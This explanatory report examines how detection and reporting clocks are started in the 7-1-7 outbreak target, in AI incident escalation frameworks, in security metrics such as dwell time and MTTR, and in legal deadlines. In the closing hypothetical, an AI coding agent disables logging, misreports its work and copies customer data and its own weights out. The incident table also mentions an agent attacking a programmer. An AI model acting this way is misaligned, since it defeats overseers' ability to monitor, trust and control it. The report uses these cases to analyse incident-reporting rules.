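| Mid to late February | 57–70 days | 66–79 days | 76–89 days |

Only the top left cell meets the target. The right-hand column uses laboratory confirmation as the end point, which isn't valid under 7-1-7 because the target treats confirmation as a response action. But WHO and Africa CDC both used that end point when they criticised the delay.

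The choice of start date also affects what people try to fix. A detection time of 10 days suggests that a district was slightly slow to recognise an unusual death, while 70 days suggests that the whole surveillance system missed Bundibugyo virus, partly because the standard test in Bunia couldn't detect it.

Uganda's detection time for the same epidemic also depends on the start date. Kayiwa and colleagues counted 6 days from when the virus crossed the border, but counting from the first known patient in Congo would have given 20. Uganda's choice is reasonable, because its clinics couldn't have found a patient who was still in another country. But if every country starts the clock when the virus crosses its border, no country's score will cover the weeks when the virus was spreading unnoticed in a neighboring country.

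Uganda's detection date, the community leader's alert on 14 May, is also questionable. WHO reported that a private hospital in Uganda took a sample from the first patient at admission on 11 May. If the doctors already suspected Ebola and wrote that down, detection took 3 days and notification took another 3, which exceeds the 1-day limit. The total is 6 days either way.

### Crossing a line slowly

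A common disease that gets steadily worse may never produce a case that looks unusual. *Delayed outbreak detection* (Bulage, Kadobera and colleagues, 2022), a training exercise for epidemiologists, describes one May when 83 of Uganda's 120 districts had more malaria than the upper limit of their normal range. Cases had been above the limit for six months on average, and no one had raised an alarm.

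The 7-1-7 rule works well here. The clock started when cases passed the limit, so the detection interval is around 180 days and still growing. The districts already had the numbers, and someone only had to compare them with the limit.

A limit that 69% of districts exceed for months may no longer describe what is normal. The districts may have exceeded it because of a national epidemic, or because the limits were out of date. If officials recalculated the limits to include the recent high months, many districts would fall back inside the normal range and their clocks would stop, even though cases had not fallen. Whoever sets the baseline therefore has a lot of influence over time zero.

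A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, makes this easy to see. It adds up small excesses over the baseline from week to week, so it can pick up a gradual rise before any one week looks alarming. The sum for week t is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − b − k)

where x(t) is that week's cases, b is the baseline and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum can't go below zero. The method gives an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold, h.

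Suppose malaria in a district rises from 30 to 52 weekly cases per 100,000 people over ten weeks. The allowance is 5 and the threshold is 20.

| Week | Cases per 100,000 | Sum with a baseline of 30 | Sum with a baseline of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 37 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 42 | 14 | 2 |
| 7 | 45 | **24** | 7 |
| 8 | 47 | 36 | 14 |
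| 9 | 49 | 50 | **23** |
| 10 | 52 | 67 | 35 |

The sum passes 20 in week 7 with a baseline of 30, and in week 9 with a baseline of 35. If the district office first records the outbreak on the last day of week 10, the detection interval is 21 days with the lower baseline and 7 days with the higher one. Raising the baseline by 5 therefore changes the result from a clear failure to a pass against the 7-day detection target.

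Changing the threshold can have the same effect. With a baseline of 30 and a threshold of 40, the alarm also comes in week 9. A simple limit of 50 cases per 100,000, with no running sum, puts emergence in week 10 and gives a detection interval of zero. An analyst could instead start the clock in week 4, when the sum rose above zero and stayed there. That gives a detection interval of 42 days, although cases had begun to rise two weeks before week 4.

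A baseline that moves with recent data is the worst choice for a slow hazard. If officials use the average of the previous four weeks, the baseline rises almost as fast as the cases. In this example, the sum is still below 7 in week 10, so there is no alarm and no start date. A baseline from earlier years avoids this, but it causes more false alarms if the disease has become permanently more common.

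A lower threshold normally produces more false alarms. If the same threshold also starts the clock, a district with a more sensitive alarm gets a worse score than other districts for an identical outbreak. Districts should therefore fix the baseline, allowance and threshold in advance, and comparisons between districts should use the same values for all of them.

### AI harms with no first day

AI incidents raise the same problem in a harder form, as Gomez and colleagues found when they tested criteria for passing an AI incident up to international level. Their framework has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

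1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Does the incident need immediate escalation? Three kinds do, whether or not anyone has come to harm: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and loss of control by the developer.
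4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one cluster.
5. What kind of harm has it done, and does the severity reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

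An incident can lead to escalation, a lesser alert or no international action. The third criterion is based on the rule that countries must notify WHO of even a single case of diseases such as smallpox. Gomez and colleagues chose the criteria from 27 candidates and rejected detection delay because it describes the monitoring system rather than the incident. That makes sense for deciding whether to escalate, but anyone who wants to know how late the warning was will have to record the delay separately.

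They then worked through ten cases:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of people without consent, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
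| An AI coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged ricin plot, with AI involvement unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
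| A pro-Kremlin network of over 280 websites seeds AI training data with disinformation | Escalate |

The framework worked best when harm came from one identifiable chain of events, as in the espionage case. But the other four incidents that qualified for escalation depended on the fourth criterion, which groups related events. None of the four has an obvious first day. The Grok images came from thousands of users who weren't working together, and no single image would have justified an international response.

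The severity scale is also hard to apply to gradual harm. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok images and the psychological harm qualified once assessed as clusters, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's written descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to add these up. So the two results seem to rest on the assessors' judgment that the total was severe, and other assessors might have disagreed.

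Gomez and colleagues identify four causes of under-detection in the rules as they stood in April 2026. Each affects the start of the clock differently.

Many rules require confirmed harm before the clock starts. A developer may notice that someone has stolen its model's weights and never find out what the thief did with them. If the clock starts with harm, it may start too late for useful action.

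Rules also tend to assess incidents one at a time, so a clock may never start for a harm made up of thousands of small events. DORA, the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, avoids this by requiring firms to assess incidents with the same root cause together.

Some legal thresholds are too vague to test. One trigger in the EU's AI Act is an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, and a company's engineers can't easily say which day that happened. California's SB 53 sets clear thresholds (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage), but they leave out many serious incidents.

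The last cause is that the rules expect discrete events, but some harms continue with no clear start or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Researchers studying 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude found a serious potential to disempower the user in fewer than 1 in 1,000, though the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Harms like these cross borders every day. A rule that required escalation whenever they were present would always be triggered, and waiting for a distinct incident would mean never escalating them.

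Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring standing conditions against tolerances, as banks do with fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and escalates when losses exceed an agreed level. For AI, the first step would be to agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures overlap but don't measure the same thing. Developers would then have to measure those harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. After that, somebody would set the tolerances, which could be breached by, for example, a sudden spike, a sustained increase or a figure above a fixed ceiling for a particular harm. The day of the breach could serve as time zero.

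This solves the dating problem well, but it has the same weakness as the malaria limits. The first baseline would include any harm already happening, so harm that started high and stayed high would look normal. A fixed ceiling would help, but someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, list acceptable baselines among the things still to be defined, and if nobody defines them, developers will in effect choose their own.

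The tolerance also needs a clear unit. If ChatGPT's user base grew by half and the share of users at risk stayed at 0.07%, the number at risk would rise from 500,000 to 750,000. The clock would then start if the tolerance were 600,000 people, but not if it were 0.08% of users.

Ten incidents can't represent every kind of AI risk, and Gomez and colleagues say that other assessors might judge some of the incidents differently. As a check, they suggest exercises with a wider range of participants.

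### Ways to handle an uncertain start

The simplest remedy is to report a range of start dates, with the evidence for each end. For the Congolese epidemic, detection took 10 to 79 days if the alert on 5 May is counted as the detection date, so the outbreak missed the 7-day target whichever start date is right. When the target is met at one end of a range and missed at the other, officials should record the result as undetermined. They can still calculate a country's pass rate twice, using the earliest and the latest plausible start dates. However, a range is harder to explain than a single number, and a minister may quote only the more favourable end.

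Starting the clock when a hazard crosses a set threshold gives one date that anybody can check. This is the natural choice for malaria and for standing conditions, provided that people set the threshold beforehand and keep the old version when they update it. However, it leaves out any harm below the threshold and has little use for a disease like Ebola, where a single case is already an outbreak.

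The clock can also start at the first available evidence, the first information that should have made someone ask questions. This is fairer to officials because it excludes the days when nobody could have known. It also separates the delay before that evidence appeared from the delay after it. If the Congolese epidemic began in mid to late February and the first good evidence was the deaths reported from 30 March, the virus spread for 30 to 43 days with no clear sign. Another 36 days passed before the alert. Better tests and more clinics might shorten the first delay, but shortening the second requires somebody to follow up on reports of deaths.

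This clock is vulnerable to hindsight because almost any earlier report can look like a warning after a disaster. Bhadelia and colleagues note that the region often has clusters of illness that nobody diagnoses. Reviewers should decide in advance what counts as a warning, for example three unexplained deaths in one place within a week. Poor surveillance also produces little evidence, so the clock starts late and the score looks better than it should. Reviewers should therefore always report the result alongside the interval from emergence.

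For AI, most of the early evidence is in developers' own systems, and Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have the least incentive to report it. An outsider could set the start of this clock only with access to the developer's logs. Even the logs wouldn't cover every case, because intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns. Legal deadlines usually start later, once a company is aware of an incident.

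Whichever clock people use, they should keep a log of revisions to the score. Each entry needs the date of the change, the new start date and the evidence for it. A log for the Congolese epidemic would show 10 or 11 days in mid-May, about 75 days in June after the CDC's model, and 66 to 93 days in August after WHO's statement. Comparisons between countries could then use the score at a fixed point, such as six months after notification, so that countries weren't marked down for investigating more thoroughly. The log should stay open for longer, since the start date may still change. Officials declared the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and investigators later traced its first human case to the previous December.

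## The intervals and averages that security teams use

Investigators can often date a computer break-in to the minute, because computers log much of what happens on them. Dwell time, the time an intruder is inside a system before being detected, therefore has a clear time zero, as long as the logs go back far enough. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reports in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that the break-ins it investigated in 2025 involving a stealthy tool called BRICKSTORM had an average dwell time of 393 days. The standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days. If investigators have to count from the oldest surviving trace, the dwell time they measure is too short.

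Many other security metrics are averages whose names begin with "mean time to". The most common are the mean times to detect, acknowledge, contain and restore. Teams calculate them over many incidents, but a single incident shows how they differ.

### One break-in on several clocks

Suppose an intruder gets into the computers of an online shop.

| Time | What happens | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June, 09:00 | The intruder logs in with a stolen password | Emergence |
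| 4 June, 09:00 | Antivirus software logs a suspicious file, but nobody looks at the log | Detection, if any record counts |
| 15 June, 09:00 | A second alert reaches the security team | Detection, as the team records it |
| 15 June, 09:10 | An analyst opens the alert | Notification |
| 15 June, 10:00 | The analyst asks the head of operations for permission to disconnect the servers | Warning reaches someone with power to act |
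| 15 June, 12:45 | The head of operations agrees | Decision |
| 15 June, 13:00 | The team disconnects the servers, which locks out the intruder and closes the shop | Action taking effect |
| 17 June, 09:00 | The shop reopens | None (recovery comes after the response) |

The team could report these times:

| Metric | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time, or time to detect | Intruder gets in | Team detects the intruder | 14 days |
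| Time to acknowledge | Alert reaches the team | Analyst starts work on it | 10 minutes |
| Time to contain | Team detects the intruder | Intruder can do no more damage | 4 hours |
| Time to restore | Service stops | Service works again | 44 hours |

A manager who sees only the 10 minutes and the 4 hours will think the team did well. Customers noticed only the 44 hours, most of which the team spent rebuilding servers after the danger had passed. Neither the manager nor the customers would know about the 14 days, which are the worst result.

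The antivirus log on 4 June would count as detection under the 7-1-7 definition. Dwell time would then be only 3 days, but the time to acknowledge would be 11 days. This result is more useful because it shows that the shop had the evidence and nobody read it. None of the four metrics separately measures the 2 hours and 45 minutes of decision latency, which made up more than half of the time to contain.

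The abbreviation MTTR is also ambiguous. *What Is MTTR?*, a guide by the software company Coralogix, lists four meanings, each with its own start and end. Mean time to recovery, for instance, covers the whole failure that customers see, including any time before the company notices it. Two teams can therefore report different MTTRs for the same incident.

### Why dwell times fell

Mandiant has published a median dwell time for many years. It was 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, and had fallen to 10 days by 2023, according to Fixed Intel. It rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

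According to longform.social, the median dwell time in 2025 was 9 days for victims that found the intruder themselves and 25 days for those that learned from an outsider. The median for victims told by an outsider was 11 days in 2024, according to ZeroHunt. Some of the 25 days may be part of the notification interval, since an outsider who spots a break-in still has to tell the victim.

Mandiant also records who first told the victim. The figure for attackers in 2024 is what remains after subtracting the other two.

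| Source of the first warning | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to reveal themselves. The ransom note ends the dwell time, even though the victim's defences have failed. As ransomware becomes more common, the median dwell time can fall without anyone getting better at detection.

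Suppose an investigator handles five spying cases with dwell times of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 days. The median is 120 days. The next year, the investigator handles five spying cases with the same dwell times, plus six ransomware attacks in which the ransom note appears 5 days after the break-in. The median is now 5 days, though the spies stayed hidden for as long as before.

Ransom notes can't directly explain the whole fall. Without the cases that attackers announced, the 2025 median would be at most 25 days, still far below the 146 days of 2015, because the median of a combined group can't be higher than the highest median among its parts. But criminals who want a quick payment have little reason to hide for months, so ransomware probably shortened dwell times in the other cases too. The 2025 median for espionage was 122 days, not far below the 2015 median for all cases. This suggests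 that victims may have become only slightly better at finding intruders who want to stay hidden.

The recent rise in dwell time is misleading in the same way. Mandiant attributes it largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and had a median dwell time of 122 days. Over the same year, the share of victims that detected the break-in themselves rose by 9 percentage points. Anyone using dwell time to judge detection should compare cases of the same type and give separate figures for cases that the attacker announced.

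### The 1-10-60 rule

The closest counterpart of 7-1-7 in computer security is the 1-10-60 rule, from the security company CrowdStrike. Under this rule, a team should detect an intruder within 1 minute, investigate within 10 minutes and contain the break-in within 60 minutes. Both rules limit the time for each of three stages, but the middle stage of 1-10-60 is investigation, which is one of the early response actions in 7-1-7.

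CrowdStrike based the rule on breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first computer to others on the same network. Containing the intruder before then usually means cleaning up one machine instead of hundreds. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) gives an average breakout time of 1 hour and 58 minutes for 2018. Summaries of the rule don't make clear whether the 60 minutes include the first two stages. A team that met the rule would finish 58 minutes before the average breakout if they do, or 47 minutes before if the three limits add up to 71 minutes.

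That margin has gone. The average breakout time for criminal groups was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest was 27 seconds, less than the 1 minute allowed for detection (CrowdStrike, 2026). A team can now meet all three limits and still finish at least half an hour after the average intruder has spread. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in another break-in, the intruder began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

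The average was always a weak basis for the rule. If some intruders wait for days before moving, they pull the average up, and most of the others break out sooner than the average. The average had risen to 9 hours by 2019, but Russian state hackers were breaking out in just under 19 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”*. A 60-minute limit was already too long for intruders that fast. A limit based on the fastest tenth of intruders would have been more useful, though much harder to meet.

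Few organisations came close even to the original limits. Vanson Bourne surveyed 1,900 senior IT and security staff for CrowdStrike in 2019, and only 11% said their organisation could detect an intruder in under a minute, according to Barracuda's *Cybersecurity teams are losing the race against time* (2019). MSSP Alert's *Organizations Need to Address “Breakout Time” CrowdStrike Report Says* gives an average of 31 hours from detecting an incident to containing it. These figures are respondents' own estimates.

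CrowdStrike says it consulted other organisations about the rule, but it also sells software for detecting and containing intruders, so it gains when customers think they respond too slowly. The reasoning may still be right, but given that interest, buyers should compare its breakout figures with other firms' data and ask which intrusions the figures cover.

The 7-1-7 limits are close to past performance, while the 1-10-60 limits are based on how fast attackers move, whether or not defenders can keep up. This ties the 1-10-60 limits more closely to the harm, but they go out of date when attackers speed up, whereas the incubation period of cholera doesn't shorten from year to year. With breakouts at 29 minutes, a team probably needs software that can disconnect a computer without waiting for a person, so somebody has to decide to allow this before the break-in.

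### The case against averages

Mean repair time began as a factory measure, where the same machine breaks in similar ways and takes a fairly predictable time to fix. Software failures and break-ins vary much more. Most are short, but a few last for weeks, and those few can dominate the mean.

Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report, tested whether a company could detect a real improvement by looking at its MTTR. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.) The data came from service failures at three companies. Davidovič ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random procedure many times and counts the results. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, a conference talk by a researcher who repeated the test, explains the method:

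1. Take a company's past incidents and divide them at random into two groups.
2. Shorten the incidents in one group, as if the company had bought a product that always works.
3. Calculate the mean duration of each group and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat with new random groups, and count how often the improvement shows up.

The next table combines the number of incidents from Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022) with Davidovič's results, as quoted in FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*

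| Company | Incidents in the data | Runs in which MTTR got worse | Runs in which MTTR improved by 15 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 798 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 350 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 2,186 | 20% | 64% |

Although the imaginary product worked every time, a manager at company B who bought it and compared averages would have had a 40% chance of concluding that it made things worse.

The cause is random variation between the groups. If incident durations have a standard deviation of s (roughly, how far they tend to lie from their mean), and each group has n incidents, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about

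s × √(2/n)

which is the typical size of the error due to chance. Suppose incidents last 100 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 200 minutes, and a new tool shortens each one by 10%. With 100 incidents in each group, the standard error is 200 × √(2/100), or about 28 minutes. The real gain is 10 minutes, so chance can easily hide it, and the average will look worse about 36% of the time. To make the gain twice the standard error, the company would need about 3,200 incidents in each group. Few companies have that many, and none would want them.

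Even that calculation may be too optimistic. *MTTR* (2024), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, simulates incidents using a power-law distribution, in which very long incidents are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. The distribution had a mean of 15 minutes, and each month had 25 incidents. Over the first 12 months, the monthly average started below 5 minutes, rose to about 12, fell steadily for five months and then rose sharply. These changes were entirely random, but a manager would have looked for causes. This distribution has an infinite standard deviation, so the formula above doesn't apply and the average settles even more slowly.

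Nobody has shown that real incidents follow a power law, and the blog post states it only as a belief. But there is good evidence for some kind of long tail. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) reports that, of 60,767 security events recorded at one organisation, the 100 largest took 25% of all response hours.

Nash repeated Davidovič's test with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, and in about a third of the runs the average got worse despite the improvement. A later version of the test, in Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, used a 10% reduction. The reduction came close to being reliably detectable in only one company's data, and that company had thousands of incidents.

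These tests show that averages are a poor way to detect small improvements, which is a narrower conclusion than Nash's view that MTTR can't show whether a team is getting better. In the example above, a tool that halved every duration would make the average look worse only about 1% of the time. A company that expects a large change can reasonably look for it in its averages if the mix of incidents stays the same.

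Nash also objects that a long incident isn't necessarily a severe one. Across the 7,000 incidents, duration had almost no correlation with severity. A 116-hour incident that consisted of updating some logs made one company's quarterly average look very bad. This evidence comes from service failures, and dwell time may matter more in a break-in, since an intruder can use the extra days to steal more. But an intruder who copies the customer database in the first hour has already done most of the damage.

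### What to report instead

Some of the critics accept that managers still want numbers. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck agree that MTTR misleads when incidents are rare, but they say engineers can't just tell a business to stop measuring and have to offer an alternative. Very large services have a better case for keeping averages. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes how Microsoft's Azure cloud service used incident metrics to decide where to invest.

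FireHydrant, which sells incident-management software, suggests calculating separate averages for each severity level, or for incidents that customers reported and incidents that staff found. Splitting the data this way would have helped with Mandiant's dwell times, but it leaves fewer incidents in each group, so random variation affects each average more.

Another way to steady an average is to leave out the extreme cases. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, argues against this, because long failures affect the most people. If customers arrive at a steady rate, an outage that lasts ten times as long catches ten times as many of them. For outages of duration X, a customer who arrives during one waits on average

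E[X²] / (2 × E[X])

where E means the average. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives an example in which half of all outages end within 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts 10 hours or more. The company's mean is just over an hour. Brooker says customers experience a mean of about 6 hours, but that is the full length of the outage they typically land in. By the formula, they wait about 3 hours for it to end, which is still far longer than the company's average.

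The choice of summary matters most when there are few incidents. Suppose a team detects ten intruders after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 157 days. The last column shows what would change if the team had found the last intruder 100 days sooner.

| Summary | Actual result | With the last intruder found after 57 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 days | 10 days |
| Median | 4.5 days | 4.5 days |
| Detected within 7 days | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
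| Longest | 157 days | 57 days |

One case halves the mean, so a reader might think the whole team had become twice as fast. The median (the 50th percentile) doesn't change, and neither does the number of incidents that meet a time limit, which is how countries report 7-1-7. Both give a fair picture of an ordinary incident, but they don't reflect a 100-day improvement in the worst one. A higher percentile, such as the 90th, reflects more of the slowest incidents, but with ten incidents it depends on only one or two cases. Nash also warns that switching to the median doesn't make small improvements easy to detect.

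A team with few incidents should therefore report the median, the number over the limit and the longest case, and review the longest case individually. A review of the 157-day case could show why nobody noticed the intruder for five months. Nash recommends such reviews in place of MTTR, and suggests tracking how hard incidents were to handle, using measures such as the number of people and teams involved and whether executives were involved. Nash would also count near misses, though people may disagree about what qualifies as one. In early 2022, a 12,000-person division at IBM began holding monthly meetings to learn from incidents, and each drew 85 to 100 people, though attendance doesn't prove that the division handles incidents better.

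## Deadlines for reporting incidents in law

A security team can choose which response times it measures, but the law usually sets a deadline once an incident is serious enough. Most of these deadlines limit the notification interval.

Five of the main rules concern data and computer security. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers breaches of personal data. NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of services such as energy, transport and cloud computing, while DORA covers banks and other financial firms. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) covers much the same services as NIS2. Listed American companies file Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to tell investors about important events.

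The rules for reporting AI incidents are newer. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A voluntary EU code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First report due | Later reports | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
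| GDPR, Article 33 | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours, where feasible | Missing details as they emerge | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Fuller report 72 hours after awareness; final report a month after that | For essential services, a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
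| DORA | Classification of an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first report; final report a month later | Set by member states |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Promptly, if there is substantial new information | Subpoena, then court action |
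| SEC Form 8-K | The company's decision that an incident is material | 4 business days | Amendment within 4 business days of learning missing details | SEC enforcement; no fixed sum |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | Set by member states |
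| EU code of practice | Awareness that the developer's model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Every 4 weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of that | Under the AI Act, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None set | Up to $1 million per violation |
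| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Learning of a critical safety incident | 72 hours | None set | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### What is in force in December 2026

CIRCIA does not yet require any private company to report incidents. Congress passed it in 2022 and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. A lapse in government funding delayed the work again, and by July 2026 CISA expected to finish in September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

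Congress wrote the 72-hour and 24-hour limits into the law itself. The main open questions are who must report and which incidents count. CISA asked companies about its proposals again at meetings in June. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) treats those meetings as a guide to how the final rule may differ from the proposals.

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches still applies in Europe, but it may be extended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. A draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would give organisations 96 hours and require them to report only breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. Currently, they must report any breach unless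 it is unlikely to pose a risk.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The June draft delays the new reporting rules until 18 months after the law enters into force, so even a quick agreement would leave the 72-hour deadline in place until about the middle of 2028.

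NIS2 is a directive, so it applies to companies through national laws. Member states had until October 2024 to pass them, and many were late. A company that operates in several countries has to check each country's law.

Article 73 of the AI Act is already in force, but it may produce few reports for some time. In June, Parliament approved amendments meant to help companies comply with the Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Commission's original proposal for these amendments postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The proposal didn't postpone Article 73 itself, but without the classification rules, a company can argue that it has no high-risk systems to report on.

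The code of practice matters more for frontier models at present. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The Act itself requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A developer that refuses to sign the code still has that duty, but without a fixed number of days in which to report.

### Awareness, materiality and classification

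Legal reporting deadlines usually run from when a company knows enough about an event, and laws differ on how much it must know. The notification interval in 7-1-7 instead starts when the event is first recorded.

Under the GDPR, the clock for reporting a breach starts when a company becomes aware of it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, defines awareness in its breach notification guidelines as a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. A company that receives a warning may investigate briefly before the clock starts, as long as it begins promptly. If an employee loses an unencrypted memory stick, the company becomes aware when it realises that the stick is gone, even if it can't tell whether anyone has read the files. If a contractor holds the data, the company becomes aware when the contractor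 tells it about the breach.

The guidelines set no limit in hours on a short investigation, but they don't allow a company to ignore a warning in order to stay unaware, and regulators can find that a company should have known sooner. Ireland's Data Protection Commission did this with Twitter after a software fault made some users' private tweets public. Twitter's Dublin company learned of the fault on 7 January 2019 and told the regulator the next day. But staff at its American parent had recognised a possible data breach by 3 January and failed to tell the Dublin company. The regulator decided that the Dublin company should have been aware by then, and fined it €450,000 for reporting late and documenting the breach poorly.

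CIRCIA's clock may start slightly sooner, because its test of reasonable belief sounds easier to meet than reasonable certainty. NIS2 also covers incidents that are capable of causing severe disruption, so an energy company may have to report an intruder who has not yet done any damage.

The SEC gives a company four business days to report an incident after determining that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but the SEC set no number of days for this. Two companies with identical break-ins can therefore have deadlines weeks apart if one company's committee meets sooner. The rule exists to inform investors, who need to know how an incident affects the business. It is a poor model for a warning system because the most uncertain incidents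 take the longest to assess.

DORA also makes the clock depend on a decision but limits how much the decision can delay the report. A bank has to classify an incident using set criteria. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves malicious access that could lead to data loss or meets at least two other thresholds, such as costs above €100,000. If the bank becomes aware of the incident at time a and classifies it as major at time c, within 24 hours, the first report is due at

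min(c + 4 hours, a + 24 hours)

where min means the earlier of the two. Suppose a bank becomes aware at 08:00 on Monday. If it classifies the incident at 10:00, it has to report by 14:00. If it takes until 06:00 on Tuesday, it has to report by 08:00, only two hours later.

The 24-hour cap doesn't bind a bank that takes longer than that to classify an incident as major. If the bank classifies the incident at 10:00 on Tuesday, after the 24 hours have passed, it has four hours from classification, so a report at 14:00 is still on time. Supervisors can ask why classification took so long, and numerical criteria make a bad excuse easier to spot than it would be under the SEC's test.

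The AI rules combine these approaches. Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the limits in the table. The outer limit should prevent a long investigation from delaying the report. However, an event is a serious incident only if the AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm, so a provider could argue that it wasn't aware of one until it knew the cause. The code of practice partly avoids this argument by starting the clock when the developer learns that its model was involved.

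Under SB 53, the reporting period begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. For theft of model weights or loss of control, the definition requires death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues criticised this trigger, among others, for waiting until harm is confirmed. Under the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, the 72-hour period could begin as soon as a developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the signed law described the period as starting when the developer determines that an incident occurred, which could be days later. Developers will need guidance from the state on what evidence is enough for that determination.

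### One incident and four due dates

Suppose a listed American AI company with European customers uses one of its own frontier models as a coding agent. On Monday 14 September 2026 at 09:00, monitoring software flags an unusual file transfer. By 09:00 on Wednesday, investigators have confirmed that the agent switched off some of the company's logging, gave engineers a false account of its work, and copied customers' conversations and part of its own weights to an outside server.

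Under SB 53, deception that injures nobody is reportable only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The safety team concludes on Monday 21 September that the behaviour meets this condition. On Friday 25 September, a board committee decides that the incident is material to investors.

| Rule | Clock starts | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 16 September, 09:00: investigators confirm the loss of personal data | 19 September, 09:00 |
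| EU code of practice | 16 September: the company learns that its model copied out its weights | 21 September (5 days) |
| SEC Form 8-K | 25 September: the committee decides the incident is material | 1 October (4 business days) |
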